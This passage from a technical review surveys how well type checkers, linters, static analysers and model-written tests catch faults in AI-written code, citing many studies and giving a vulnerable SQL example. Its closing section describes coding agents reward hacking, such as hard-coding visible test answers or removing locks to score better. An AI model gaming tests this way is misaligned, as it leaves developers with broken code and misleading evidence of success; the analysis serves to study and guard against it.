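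Constrained decoding may still help small models that a developer runs locally, especially as a second attempt after a failure. It needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services generally did not provide in full when Mündler and colleagues wrote. Its benefits shrink as models improve. Biagiola and colleagues advise designers to make sure first that a constrainer never accepts an invalid program. That priority seems doubtful when a compiler will check the result anyway. An invalid program that gets through then requires another attempt, whereas blocking valid programs made the models worse. *ChopChop* (2025), another type-constrained decoding system, is easier to build if it is allowed to accept some invalid programs.

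### The share of faults that types can catch

The best-known estimate of how many bugs type checking catches comes from JavaScript that people wrote years before coding agents existed. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) took 400 fixed bugs from public projects and restored the code to just before each fix. They added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran TypeScript 2.0, which reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 18.5%). One typical mistake was passing the string "0" to a function that adds numbers, so that 3 + "0" gives "30".

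Of the bugs that types could not detect, 78% were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do. Wrong text, such as a mistyped web address, was also common. Detecting 22 of the 60 detectable bugs required turning on the strict `null` checks that TypeScript 2.0 introduced.

Gao and colleagues regard 15% as an underestimate, because public bugs have usually survived testing and review, and a type checker would also catch mistakes that programmers otherwise fix before anyone else sees them. But they knew where each bug was when they wrote the annotations. To catch the same bugs, a developer would have needed equally precise types there already.

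We can make a similar estimate for AI-written code from the results of Mündler and colleagues. Without constraints, about 2,540 of the 6,120 programs failed their unit tests, and 540 of these did not compile, so the compiler would have caught about 21% of the wrong programs. The share ranged from 8% for Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval to 36% for CodeLlama on MBPP. These were first drafts of short exercises by models that are now old, so the figure for a current agent in a large project could be quite different.

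*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents in typed and untyped languages within one company's codebase. The company switched from Claude Opus to GLM, a model that it ran on its own hardware, and the study counted how many commits were fixes:

| Language | Fixes with Opus | Fixes with GLM |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) |
| Python | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

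The study attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to the compiler, which exposes some of the model's errors before the agent commits its work. That is plausible, but the two languages probably served different purposes in the codebase, and some kinds of work need more fixes in any language. With Opus, the difference between the two languages was small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison suggests that a type checker helps more with a weaker model, but it doesn't show how much more.

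Types also change which kinds of bugs remain. *From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 popular TypeScript projects. The largest group, 172 bugs, came from build tools and configuration, although 40 of those were from a single project. Another 88 were misuses of a library or other interface, such as passing two arguments in the wrong order, which the compiler cannot detect if both have the same type. There were 59 logic errors and only four runtime crashes. Another 75 were type errors that the compiler did not catch, often because of casts, missing annotations or `any`.

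## Linters and static analysers on AI-written code

A type checker accepts any text where a program expects text, even if it came from a stranger and the program will run it as a command. Linters and larger static analysers check for dangers like this.

### From source text to warning

This Python function counts the rows in a database table that a visitor to a website has chosen:

```python
def count_rows(request, cursor):
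    table = request.args["table"]
    query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table}"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()[0]
```

A visitor who sends database code instead of a table name can make the database run it. This attack is known as SQL injection.

An analyser first parses the code into a tree. The third line becomes an assignment with two branches, one for the variable `query` and one for a string that joins fixed text to the value of `table`. The tree leaves out spacing and comments, so reformatting the code doesn't change it.

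The analyser then compares the tree with its patterns. Bandit, a security linter for Python, has a pattern for database commands assembled from pieces, so it reports the third line. The pattern doesn't depend on where `table` came from, so Bandit would give the same warning if the second line were the harmless `table = "users"`.

Data-flow analysis can avoid that false alarm. It needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and a list of sinks, which are operations that are dangerous when given such data. Here the analyser follows the value from `request.args` into `table`, then `query`, then `cursor.execute`. It warns only if a path connects a source to a sink. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Bandit and Semgrep, which match patterns in the syntax, with CodeQL, which stores the program in a database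 and traces data across functions.

Tracing misses a fault when its source or sink is not on the lists. It also produces false warnings. *ZeroFalse* (2025) explains that analysers often assume a program can take every path through its code, so that they miss as little as possible. They then warn about paths that can never occur, and about data that the developer's own code has already made safe.

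### A lint rule in place of a sentence

A project's rules file might say "Never use floating-point numbers for money". Floating-point numbers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and in Python `int(19.99 * 100)` gives 1998. A short script can look for two common ways in which such numbers enter a program, decimal literals and division with `/`:

```python
import ast, sys

failed = False
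for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
        slash = isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.Div)
        literal = isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and isinstance(node.value, float)
        if slash or literal:
            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: keep money in whole cents")
            failed = True
sys.exit(failed)
```

The project runs the script on its billing files before each merge. This function fails:

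```python
def ticket_price(people: int) -> int:
    return int(19.99 * 100) * people    # 1998 cents each
```

This one passes:

```python
def ticket_price(people: int) -> int:
    return 1999 * people
```

The script works the same way in every session and takes up no room in the model's prompt, unlike the sentence. But it checks only the two patterns. It misses `float("19.99")` and `total /= n`, which Python's parser represents with a different kind of node. It also wrongly rejects `folder / "invoice.pdf"`, because Python uses the slash to join file paths too. A developer can fix these cases with a few more lines.

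Many projects keep such rules in prose even when a tool already enforces them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* found instructions that repeat the work of linters or formatters in 62 of 100 rules files. Some teams use linters to enforce their rules instead. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which the company's agent, Codex, wrote all the code. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, notes that the team used custom linters to enforce the code's intended architecture.

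### Warnings as feedback to the model

An agent can also read the warnings and revise its code. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested this with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks. They used Bandit for security and Pylint, a general linter, for style, documentation and likely errors. In each round, their software inserted some of the warnings into the code at the lines concerned and asked the model for a new version. It kept the new version if it scored at least as well on the unit tests and on a weighted count of warnings. The process ran for up to ten rounds. With five warnings per round, the results were:

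| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a Bandit security warning | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| With a Pylint style or documentation warning | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| With a Pylint reliability warning | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| With a Pylint error | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Passing the unit tests | 37.2% | 47.5% |

Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. About 5% of rounds introduced a new security problem. Showing the model only one warning at a time worked less well and left style warnings in 32.6% of programs.

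The rise in passing tests may not be due to the linters, because the prompts also included error messages from failed tests. In the other rows, Bandit and Pylint supplied both the feedback and the score, so those figures show that GPT-4o can remove warnings but not how many faults it fixed.

An example in the paper shows the difference. The model received a function much like `count_rows`, with a warning about SQL injection, and changed the query to this:

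```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder that the database fills in safely, which is the standard defence against injection. But SQLite, the database in this task, allows placeholders only for values, not table names, so the new query fails for every table. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. A sound repair would accept only names from a list of known tables. Bandit could still report that version, because the program would still assemble the query from pieces.

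### Warnings compared with successful attacks

To find out how well warnings match real faults, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the analyser. Lunghi and colleagues used two benchmarks that run the code. BaxBench attacks web applications while they are running, and SecEvalPlus has security tests for shorter programs. The table covers programs that worked as intended and that the models wrote without any feedback. Its last two columns follow from the precision and recall that Lunghi and colleagues report for Semgrep and Bandit together:

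| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure ones flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 166 | 32% | 36% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5 72B | 67 | 41% | 31% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 347 | 4% | 2% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5 72B | 280 | 5% | 6% |

In two of the four rows, the analysers flagged insecure programs slightly less often than the other programs. On SecEvalPlus, they missed about 95% of the insecure programs, because many of the weaknesses it tests for have no pattern that a rule can match. On BaxBench, the most common warning was about servers that accept connections from any network address, which the tasks required. Some of the other programs may have weaknesses that none of the attacks tested for, so the false-alarm rates could be somewhat too high.

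In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples and studied the 654 that produced no warnings. An AI model flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of these, and an agent then successfully attacked 83 of them in a sandbox, or 12.7% of the 654. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary AI-written code, because most of the confirmed weaknesses came from one dataset of deliberately risky programs and the same model both proposed and confirmed them. The two static tools took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 files, while the AI stages took almost 29 hours.

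Counting warnings can also hide a difference between two bodies of code. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared C++ solutions by three open-weight models with human solutions to the same programming-contest problems. The analyser cppcheck flagged 34 to 46% of the AI-written programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones. But 9.3% of the AI-written programs failed run-time checks for memory errors and arithmetic overflow, compared with 2.6% of the human ones. Most of cppcheck's warnings concerned code quality, and longer programs had more of them.

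*Broken by Default* (2026) makes the most extreme claim about missed faults. Its authors, Blain and Noiseux, founded the company behind the tool they promote. They report that six established analysers missed 88 of 90 faults that their own tool had proved with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. A typical case is C code that reserves memory for `n` four-byte numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, if `n` is 2^30 + 1, multiplying it by four wraps around, and the program reserves only four bytes.

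However, the solver could choose any `n`, so its proof shows that some value would cause an overflow, not that the surrounding program lets `n` grow that large. Most current machines also calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where this `n` causes no overflow. Blain and Noiseux confirmed six of the seven findings they tried to exploit, but these included a weak password hash and an SQL injection as well as memory faults. The established tools probably miss many overflows of this kind, but 88 of 90 likely overstates how many real faults they missed.

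### Whether the fault disappears with the warning

Lunghi and colleagues also measured what happens when a model acts on warnings. In one method, Semgrep ran after each line the model wrote. If Semgrep raised a warning, the software deleted the code from that line onwards, added the warning and some advice to the prompt, and let the model continue.

They compared this method and three others across three models on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. With the line-by-line method, DeepSeek's share of working programs without warnings rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, and its share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise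 its own code, without any analyser, raised the share of working, secure programs almost as much, to 63.5%, but used about eleven times as many tokens.

The security figures for RiskyPy are rough because they rely on an AI model's judgements. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. But this imprecision can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 12 improvements and two.

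Lunghi and colleagues also classified what happened to each warning under the line-by-line method. These are the cases from all three benchmarks where the original program worked but was insecure and the warning then disappeared:

| Model | Works and is secure | Works but is still insecure | No longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15 | 20 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1 | 9 | 24 |

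Even with the best model, removing the warning gave a working, secure program only about half the time. The middle column overstates how often the model removed only the pattern that triggered the warning, because it includes some programs where the model fixed the reported weakness but left another.

The success rate depended heavily on the kind of repair. One rule requires a safer XML parser, which usually means swapping one library for another. For that rule, DeepSeek produced 30 secure programs and broke two. Another rule flags `eval`, which runs text as code, and removing it often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek succeeded in 21 of 33 cases, but Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in two of 63 and broke the program in 23.

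False alarms also broke working applications. BaxBench runs each application in a container, so the server has to accept connections from outside the container. Semgrep flagged the setting that allows this, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases where the original application had worked, although their instructions were to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task.

A change can also introduce a weakness without triggering a warning, because rules match dangerous code and may not detect the removal of protective code. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that deleted the function that validated user input when asked to simplify a program. Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported anything new.

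Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano revise programs in series of ten revisions, with and without a gate that rejected any revision in which Semgrep reported new vulnerabilities. The gate prevented any increase in serious Semgrep findings. But an AI reviewer found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of the gated series, compared with 12.5% of the ungated ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan led the model to make riskier changes. This explanation is speculative, and if each group had 96 series, as in their other experiments, the percentages represent 20 and 12 series, a difference that could be due to chance. With a gate that combined Semgrep and unit tests, the rate was 12.5%, the same as with no gate.

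Warnings from a data-flow analyser have done somewhat better. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini five rounds of feedback from CodeQL. The share of programs in which CodeQL found no vulnerabilities rose by 5.0 percentage points. The share that passed hidden tests of both function and security rose by 6.7 points, so the model had fixed real faults. Feedback from the team's own system, which attacks the running program, raised the hidden-test score by 25.2 points.

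### When false alarms are worth reading

Suppose that agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty. A rule catches 80% of the faulty changes and also flags 5% of the clean ones:

true alarms: 0.80 × 20 = 16

false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, are real. The rule correctly passes 95% of the clean changes, but there are so many clean changes that the false alarms on the other 5% outnumber the faults. The other 935 changes contain the four faults that the rule missed.

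A reader who checks every alarm finds one fault for about every four alarms. Someone who reads changes at random would need to read 50 changes to find one. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, finding a fault takes about 41 minutes. That time is worth spending if the fault could expose customer data and no later check is likely to catch it, but not if the fault is a badly named variable.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before the check, the odds that a change is faulty are 20 to 980. An alarm multiplies these odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 80/5 = 16, so the odds become 16 to 49. If the two rates are equal, an alarm leaves the odds unchanged. For DeepSeek's applications on BaxBench the ratio was about 0.9, so reading those alarms would have been no better than picking applications at random.

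Reducing false alarms usually helps the reader more than catching the last few faults. If the rule flagged only 1% of clean changes, 16 of about 26 alarms would be real. If it instead caught every fault but still flagged 5% of clean changes, only 20 of 69 would be real. If faults were rarer, with only two faulty changes in 1,000, a reader would have to check about 32 alarms for each fault found. Where the code has none of the faults a rule looks for, every alarm is false, as all 31 were in Dhuri's study.

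An AI model can filter the alarms before a person reads them. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which models inspected static analysis warnings with 81% precision and 95% recall. At those rates, the person would receive about 19 of the 65 alarms, and 15 of them would be real. But precision depends on the share of alarms that are false, so it would probably be lower here, where that share is three quarters.

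Sending all the alarms straight to the coding agent saves the reader's time, but the agent may break clean changes. If it repairs half of the 16 faulty changes but breaks more than eight of the 49 clean ones (about one in six), the code ends up with more faulty changes than before, unless tests catch the damage. Lunghi and colleagues therefore advise developers to filter out warnings that conflict with the task before they reach the model, and to forward only those from rules with a simple, local repair.

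## Tests written by the same model as the code

A test suite can catch a bad repair, or any other fault, only if its expected answers are right. Testers call the difficulty of obtaining these answers the oracle problem. Some answers are easy to work out by hand, such as 100 cents divided by 4. But often the only easy way to find out what a program should return is to run it, and a faulty program returns the wrong answer. When a coding agent uses the same model to write the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task may affect both, and the faulty code may then pass.

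### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty bill splitter also writes this test:

```python
assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

The test runs the faulty line on a bill that loses a cent, and it passes. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, give definitions that describe this situation. Write *f*(*t*) for the faulty program's output on test *t*, *p*(*t*) for a correct program's output, and oracle(*t*) for the expected answer in the test. Then

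*t* triggers the fault if *f*(*t*) ≠ *p*(*t*)

*t* detects the fault if *f*(*t*) ≠ *p*(*t*) and *f*(*t*) ≠ oracle(*t*)

If the oracle is always right, every test that triggers the fault also detects it. These are four possible tests of the bill splitter:

| Input | Expected answer | Faulty version | Correct version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 among 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Passes | Passes | Not triggered |
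| 100 among 3 | 33, 33, 33 | Passes | Fails | Triggered, not detected |
| 100 among 3 | 34, 33, 33 | Fails | Passes | Detected |
| 100 among 3 | 34, 34, 34 | Fails | Fails | Depends on the definition |

The last test counts as a detection under the formula, but it would also reject a correct program. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), from the same group in Luxembourg, counts a detection only if the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one.

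### What the model sees before it writes the tests

Konstantinou and colleagues wanted to know whether a model writes worse tests after it has written faulty code. They took Python exercises from three collections, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, and asked five models for ten solutions to each exercise. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They kept the solutions that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one of the collection's reference tests, then removed any that failed more than half of those tests. If several faulty solutions to an exercise remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

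Each model then wrote tests both in the conversation where it had produced the faulty code and in a new conversation where it saw only the task description. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models detected more faults without the code, with gains ranging from 7.9 percentage points (Llama) to 17.7 points (GPT-4.1-mini).

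A new conversation does not help if it includes the code. When the models received both the description and the faulty program, their fault detection rate was 9 to 18 points lower than with the description alone. Giving them the description as well as the code, rather than the code alone, raised the rate by only 1.9 points on average.

Other prompting strategies did not solve the problem either. Konstantinou and colleagues asked the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step before writing the tests, or to question and correct their first draft. With each strategy, the share of faults detected was on average 13 to 16 percentage points lower than with tests written from the description. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned and corrected its first draft, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description, but those tests detected fewer faults.

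The difference appears to lie in the expected answers. For every model, tests from both workflows executed an average of at least 95% of the lines. Tests written from the description detected the most faults, even though they often triggered fewer than the other tests did. Models that saw the code chose inputs that triggered the fault but used the faulty output as the expected answer.

These are small or inexpensive models, and the exercises are short. But Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same effect with 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, on 233 real defects from Java projects. One defect was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should return true when it compares "abc" with the same letters stored in a `StringBuilder`, a Java object for editable text, but the faulty version returned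 false. A model given this code wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal. Across the whole set, models given the faulty code wrote more tests that asserted the wrong behaviour, and fewer that exposed the defect, than models given the corrected code.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Developers often judge a test suite by how thoroughly it exercises the code. Suppose a shop gives members five dollars off:

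```python
def price(cents: int, member: bool) -> int:
    if member:
        cents = cents - 500
    return cents

assert price(2000, True) == 1500
assert price(2000, False) == 2000
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. The first test alone reaches 100%. Branch coverage also requires every decision to go both ways, so it needs the second test, in which the customer is not a member.

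Mutation testing makes small changes to the program, such as replacing the minus sign with a plus, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out mutants that behave exactly like the original. The two tests above kill any mutant that reverses the condition, flips the sign or changes the amount.

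The suite does well on all three measures, but `price(300, True)` returns −200, or minus two dollars, because the function lacks a check for small purchases. A suite can meet all three criteria without testing for code that is missing.

Hamidi and colleagues measured how well these criteria work on AI-written code. They used the same five models and three collections as the other Luxembourg study, plus a fourth collection, NaturalCodeBench. To get more faults, they also used vague or incomplete versions of the task descriptions. Of 233,300 generated programs, 73,785 were faulty. They removed the 43,272 that failed more than a quarter of the available tests, because those faults were easy to trigger. From the rest, they kept only the hardest fault to trigger for each task and model, which left 6,066.

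The models then wrote about ten tests per faulty program. For each criterion, Hamidi and colleagues picked tests at random, keeping those that raised the score, until the selection scored as well as the full set. They repeated this 100 times per fault. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and collection:

| Criterion | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
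| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation testing | 32.2% | 1.8% |

These rates cover only the harder faults in AI-written code. About 59% of the faulty programs were excluded as too easy, and nearly every test triggered the faults in the easiest of those. Choosing the hardest fault for each task lowered the triggering rates further. The models were mostly small, and a current agent would probably do better.

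The gap between the two columns is more informative, because faults were selected by how hard they were to trigger, not by how hard they were to recognise. Only about one in twenty triggered faults was also detected. Some of that gap may come from the vague descriptions, which can leave the right answer unclear. But it is far larger than any difference between the criteria, so switching from statement coverage to the much more demanding mutation testing would have gained little here. Coverage is still useful for finding code that no test runs, but a high score is almost no evidence that the expected answers are right.

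### Writing the tests from the description

The easiest remedy is to have the agent write the tests before the code, or in a separate session without access to the code. The rise from 14% to 25% is the best evidence for this. The description does not have to be very good. When Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three deliberately weakened versions of each description, the resulting tests still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written with the code in view.

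Existing code often has no description. For such code, Zhao and colleagues propose a first prompt that warns the model the code may be faulty and asks it to write a specification of what the method is meant to do. A second prompt then asks for tests and includes the specification but not the code. In the `StringBuilder` example, the specification described the correct comparison, and the new test exposed the defect. Across the set, this approach detected more defects without noticeably more false alarms on correct code. Adding the specification while keeping the code in the prompt did little to stop the model from copying the fault.

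Hamidi and colleagues tried to repair existing tests by keeping the inputs that triggered a fault, hiding the code, and asking the model to write new expected outputs from the description. Average fault detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5% for the suites chosen by mutation score, but did not change with any model for the suites chosen by statement or branch coverage. They attribute the lack of change to the inputs staying the same, but the inputs also stayed the same in the mutation suites. An error in the experiment seems more likely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

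Having a separate session write the tests cannot help when the task description is wrong. Suppose a developer tells the agent that the bill always divides evenly. The agent may then write code that drops the remainder, and a separate session given the same description has no reason to test splitting 100 cents among 3 people. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Verification Trap* by adding one false sentence to each programming task. With three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of tests whose inputs contradicted the false sentence fell by 10 to 19 percentage points.

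They then had models write 64 programs per task and used model-written tests to choose one. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini's tests led to a correct program in 87% of tasks with the original description and 73% with the false sentence. At least one of the 64 programs was still correct in 87% of tasks with the false sentence, so the tests sometimes led to a wrong program when a correct one was available. Removing the sentence only from the tester's prompt reduced these mistakes, but a developer who knew to do that would have corrected the description in the first place. The models in this study are old and mostly small, and a stronger one might flag the false sentence.

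### Having a person check the expected answers

Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the expected answers. Neither Luxembourg study measured how many faults this checking would catch, but the triggering rates give an upper limit. If somebody had corrected every expected answer, the tests would have detected the 32 to 39% of hard faults that they triggered, instead of 1 to 2%. Checking about ten tests per program is manageable for an important function, but not for everything an agent writes in a day.

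Wrong expected answers also cause most test errors when the code is correct. Alves, Rocha and colleagues had GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 write tests for the reference solutions in HumanEval (*Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, 2025). When they ran the tests, 64% of the 151 errors were failed assertions. A reviewer can therefore read the inputs and expected answers first and spend less time on the rest of the test code.

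People disagree about correct behaviour too, especially in software they do not know well. For *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), two of the paper's authors judged 50 bug reports that an agent had written about popular Python packages. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One report described a function for the date of Easter that returned days that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars, though they accepted that it was confusing. A developer who requested the code is in a better position to judge than these reviewers were.

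Tests written by people can also miss bugs. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt et al., 2026) compared tests written by AI models with the projects' existing human-written tests on 29 real Python bugs. The models' tests detected 69% of the bugs, and the human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison favours the models because they received information relevant to the bug, while the people had written general-purpose tests. It does show that a model can write effective tests when it has good information about what might be wrong.

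### Using a different model as the tester

Having a second model write the tests might avoid repeating the first one's mistakes, but it helps less if different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that errors in AI-written programs cluster tightly, while human errors are much more varied.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured this overlap by repeating a well-known experiment from 1986. Five coding agents, running models from several companies, wrote programs in three languages from the same specification, which describes when to launch a missile interceptor. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

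The programs still differed enough to be useful. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios never failed. A developer could similarly use a second model's program as an oracle, comparing the two outputs on many inputs and investigating every difference. This would miss the shared failures, many of which came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Clarifying those parts would help every model given the specification.

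The closest evidence on using a second model as a checker comes from code review, not tests. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus. Only ten of the pieces were code, and on those Opus in a fresh session was the best single reviewer.

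A different model is therefore worth trying for writing the tests if it is at least as capable as the one that wrote the code. The evidence is stronger for hiding the code from the model that writes the tests, and this requires nothing extra.

### Property-based tests written by agents

Property-based tests reduce the oracle problem, because an agent that does not work out how to split 100 cents among 3 people may still know that the shares must add up to the total. The difficulty shifts to generating inputs that break the rule. This test has the right rule but can never detect the lost cent:

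```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(0, 10_000), n=st.integers(1, 10))
def test_no_cent_lost(total, n):
    assume(total % n == 0)
    assert sum(split_bill(total, n)) == total
```

The `assume` line discards every input that does not satisfy its condition, and here those are exactly the bills on which the function fails.

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, tested how well agents write such tests. They inserted 365 faults into 40 real Python libraries, choosing faults that the libraries' own tests did not catch and that simple random inputs would rarely trigger. The agents could read the faulty code, but only the documentation stated the correct behaviour. One prompt simply asked for a failing test, and the other asked for property-based tests covering the documented behaviour. These are the shares of faults that five of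 the nine models found:

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The large gain for Opus 4.8 is weak evidence about whether property-based testing itself helps. With the open-ended prompt, the model usually stopped after finding one fault, which the wording allowed. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification produced almost the full gain, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two instructions.

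In a sample of failures with the open-ended prompt, 59% came from wrong expected answers and 32% from too few hand-picked inputs. With the property-based prompt, the most common problems were an `assume` that excluded the inputs that mattered (31%) and too narrow a range of values (31%). A reviewer of a property-based test should therefore read the input generator as carefully as the rule.

The two kinds of test work well together because they fail for different reasons. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 317 of the 365 faults with property-based tests, and adding its own ordinary tests raised this to 347. Adding tests from seven other models, using both prompts, raised the total only to 363, a smaller gain than Sonnet 4.6 got from adding the second kind of test.

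Agents also find faults this way in widely used software. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports. In a sample of 50 reports, 56% were valid, which works out to about $10 in model fees per valid bug. One valid bug was in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function that should never produce negative random numbers sometimes did. The maintainers accepted a fix.

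In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 109, of which 65 were new, rejected three, and not yet responded to the rest. Of the 180, 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss.

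In one case, the agent tested a text-replacement function described in the manual for the database ArangoDB by comparing its results with those of Python's replace function. When the input was empty, ArangoDB's function returned "null" instead of an empty string. In a sample of the agent's tests, 78% checked a rule stated in documentation, and 41% compared the output with a second run or another implementation.

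Many failures of these tests are false alarms. When Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures from an earlier stage of the study, only nine were real faults. The low rejection rate applies to reports sent after an AI model had filtered the failures and a person had read every report. Reviewing failures still takes less human effort than checking every expected answer, because a person reads only the cases where the program and the rule disagree.

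However, people had written most of this software, so these results do not show how often an agent's properties repeat a mistake in its own code. Maaz and colleagues cite a 2025 system that comes closer to testing this. One model wrote the code and another wrote properties from the task description. The first model then received the failures and produced better code than it did with ordinary example tests. An agent could also make its tests pass by weakening a property as easily as by changing an expected answer, so properties need protection from later edits.

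## Agents that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

Correct expected answers do not make a test suite safe if the agent can see them, because it can write code that fits those particular answers. Suppose a developer's tests split 100 cents among 4 people and among 3, and both expected answers are right. Each of these versions passes:

```python
# Version A
def split_bill(total, n):
    shares = [total // n] * n
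    if total % n:
        shares[0] += 1      # the first person pays an extra cent
    return shares

# Version B
def split_bill(total, n):
    answers = {(100, 4): [25, 25, 25, 25], (100, 3): [34, 33, 33]}
    return answers[total, n]
```

With 200 cents and 3 people, version A loses a cent and version B crashes. Version B makes sense only as a way to pass the tests. Version A looks like an honest mistake by someone who thought that at most one cent could be left over. But an agent that added the extra cent just to make the second test pass could have written the same code.

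Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) count a solution as reward hacking if unwanted behaviour improved its score and it was chosen for that reason, whatever the agent intended. For example, a program may have a fault that lets two of its parts corrupt each other's data when they run at the same moment. This is an ordinary fault if the tests happen to miss it, but it is reward hacking if an agent removed the locks that prevented it because the program then ran faster. Codex CLI's failures on Dhuri's hidden tests were not reward hacking, because they came from how it read an ambiguous rule.

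### Why repeated editing weakens a pass

Suppose a test suite lets through 5% of wrong programs, and an agent solves half of its tasks at the first attempt and can never solve the other half. If it gets one attempt per task, the probability that a passing program is correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

Now let the agent make up to 20 attempts at each task. If every wrong attempt has a separate 5% chance of passing, at least one of the 20 passes with probability 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. The probability that a passing program is correct falls to

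0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64) ≈ 61%

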